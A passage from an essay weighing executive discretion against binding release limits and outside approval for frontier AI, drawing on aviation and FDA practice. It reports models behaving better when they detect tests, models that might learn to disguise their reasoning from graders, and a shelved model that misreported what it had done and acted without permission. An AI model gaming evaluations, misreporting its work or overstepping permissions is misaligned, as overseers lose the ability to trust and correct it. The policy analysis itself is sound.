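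Developers also tend to write the test, run it and decide what the result means. Flight crews score their own trips, but they don't usually design the form or set the cut-offs. Outsiders can at least grade the developers' rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which it adapts from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These grades measure what a company has promised, so a company could score well without keeping its promises.

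Finally, a model may behave better when it detects a test, a problem that none of the eight rules solves. Operational risk forms have no equivalent, because the weather, for example, doesn't improve when a crew assesses it. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which this blocks further progress. They also recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model in training, so that it doesn't learn to disguise its reasoning.

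### Should executives keep the last word?

The first argument for executive discretion is that the tests are poor. A binding limit based on a bad test would block some safe models and let some dangerous ones through. Executives can also respond to facts that nobody foresaw when setting the thresholds. OpenAI had no test for flattery when its expert testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off, but a sensible manager could have stopped the update because of the testers' concern.

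Discretion also lets executives block a release that the risk scores would allow. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Thezvi, who quotes the interview, adds that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. An executive who could only apply capability thresholds might have had no grounds to shelve the model.

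Supporters of binding limits can accept most of this, because a limit can restrict approvals without restricting refusals. Air ambulance pilots may refuse any flight, but nobody can approve one below the weather minimums. An AI company could likewise be free to delay any model but barred from releasing one that fails a required test. This answers the argument from restrictive overrides, and much of the argument from unforeseen facts, since such facts are more often a reason to stop than to go ahead.

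One unresolved objection is that a release limit based on a bad test could keep a useful model off the market, including one that helps people defend their computer systems. If the limit applied to only one company, a less careful rival might also take the lead.

The case for binding limits or outside approval rests mainly on incentives. The people who decide on a release control the schedule and profit from going ahead. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet, but the competitive pressure is not in dispute. OpenAI complains that it has to make costly safety choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. A shared limit would reduce that cost, because a careful company would no longer fall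 behind competitors by stopping.

Opponents can reply that a rule will only produce paperwork if nobody can properly measure compliance, or that companies will train their models to pass the required test. Outside approval partly avoids these problems because it lets someone who doesn't sell the product use judgement. The FDA, for example, reads the evidence, hears its advisers and can ask for more trials, rather than comparing a total score with a cut-off.

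It is unclear who that would be. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could improve the tests, but companies would again be writing their own rules. A government regulator would be more independent, but would need staff who understand the models and can get access to the evidence. METR's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard that is. Mother Jones reports that the three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

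Speed is another difficulty. Even after a favourable vote, the FDA took a median of 74 days to approve a new drug, while OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the month after GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could reserve full review for models significantly more capable than any it has already cleared. Someone would then have to decide which models met that test, a judgement Anthropic currently makes about its own models.
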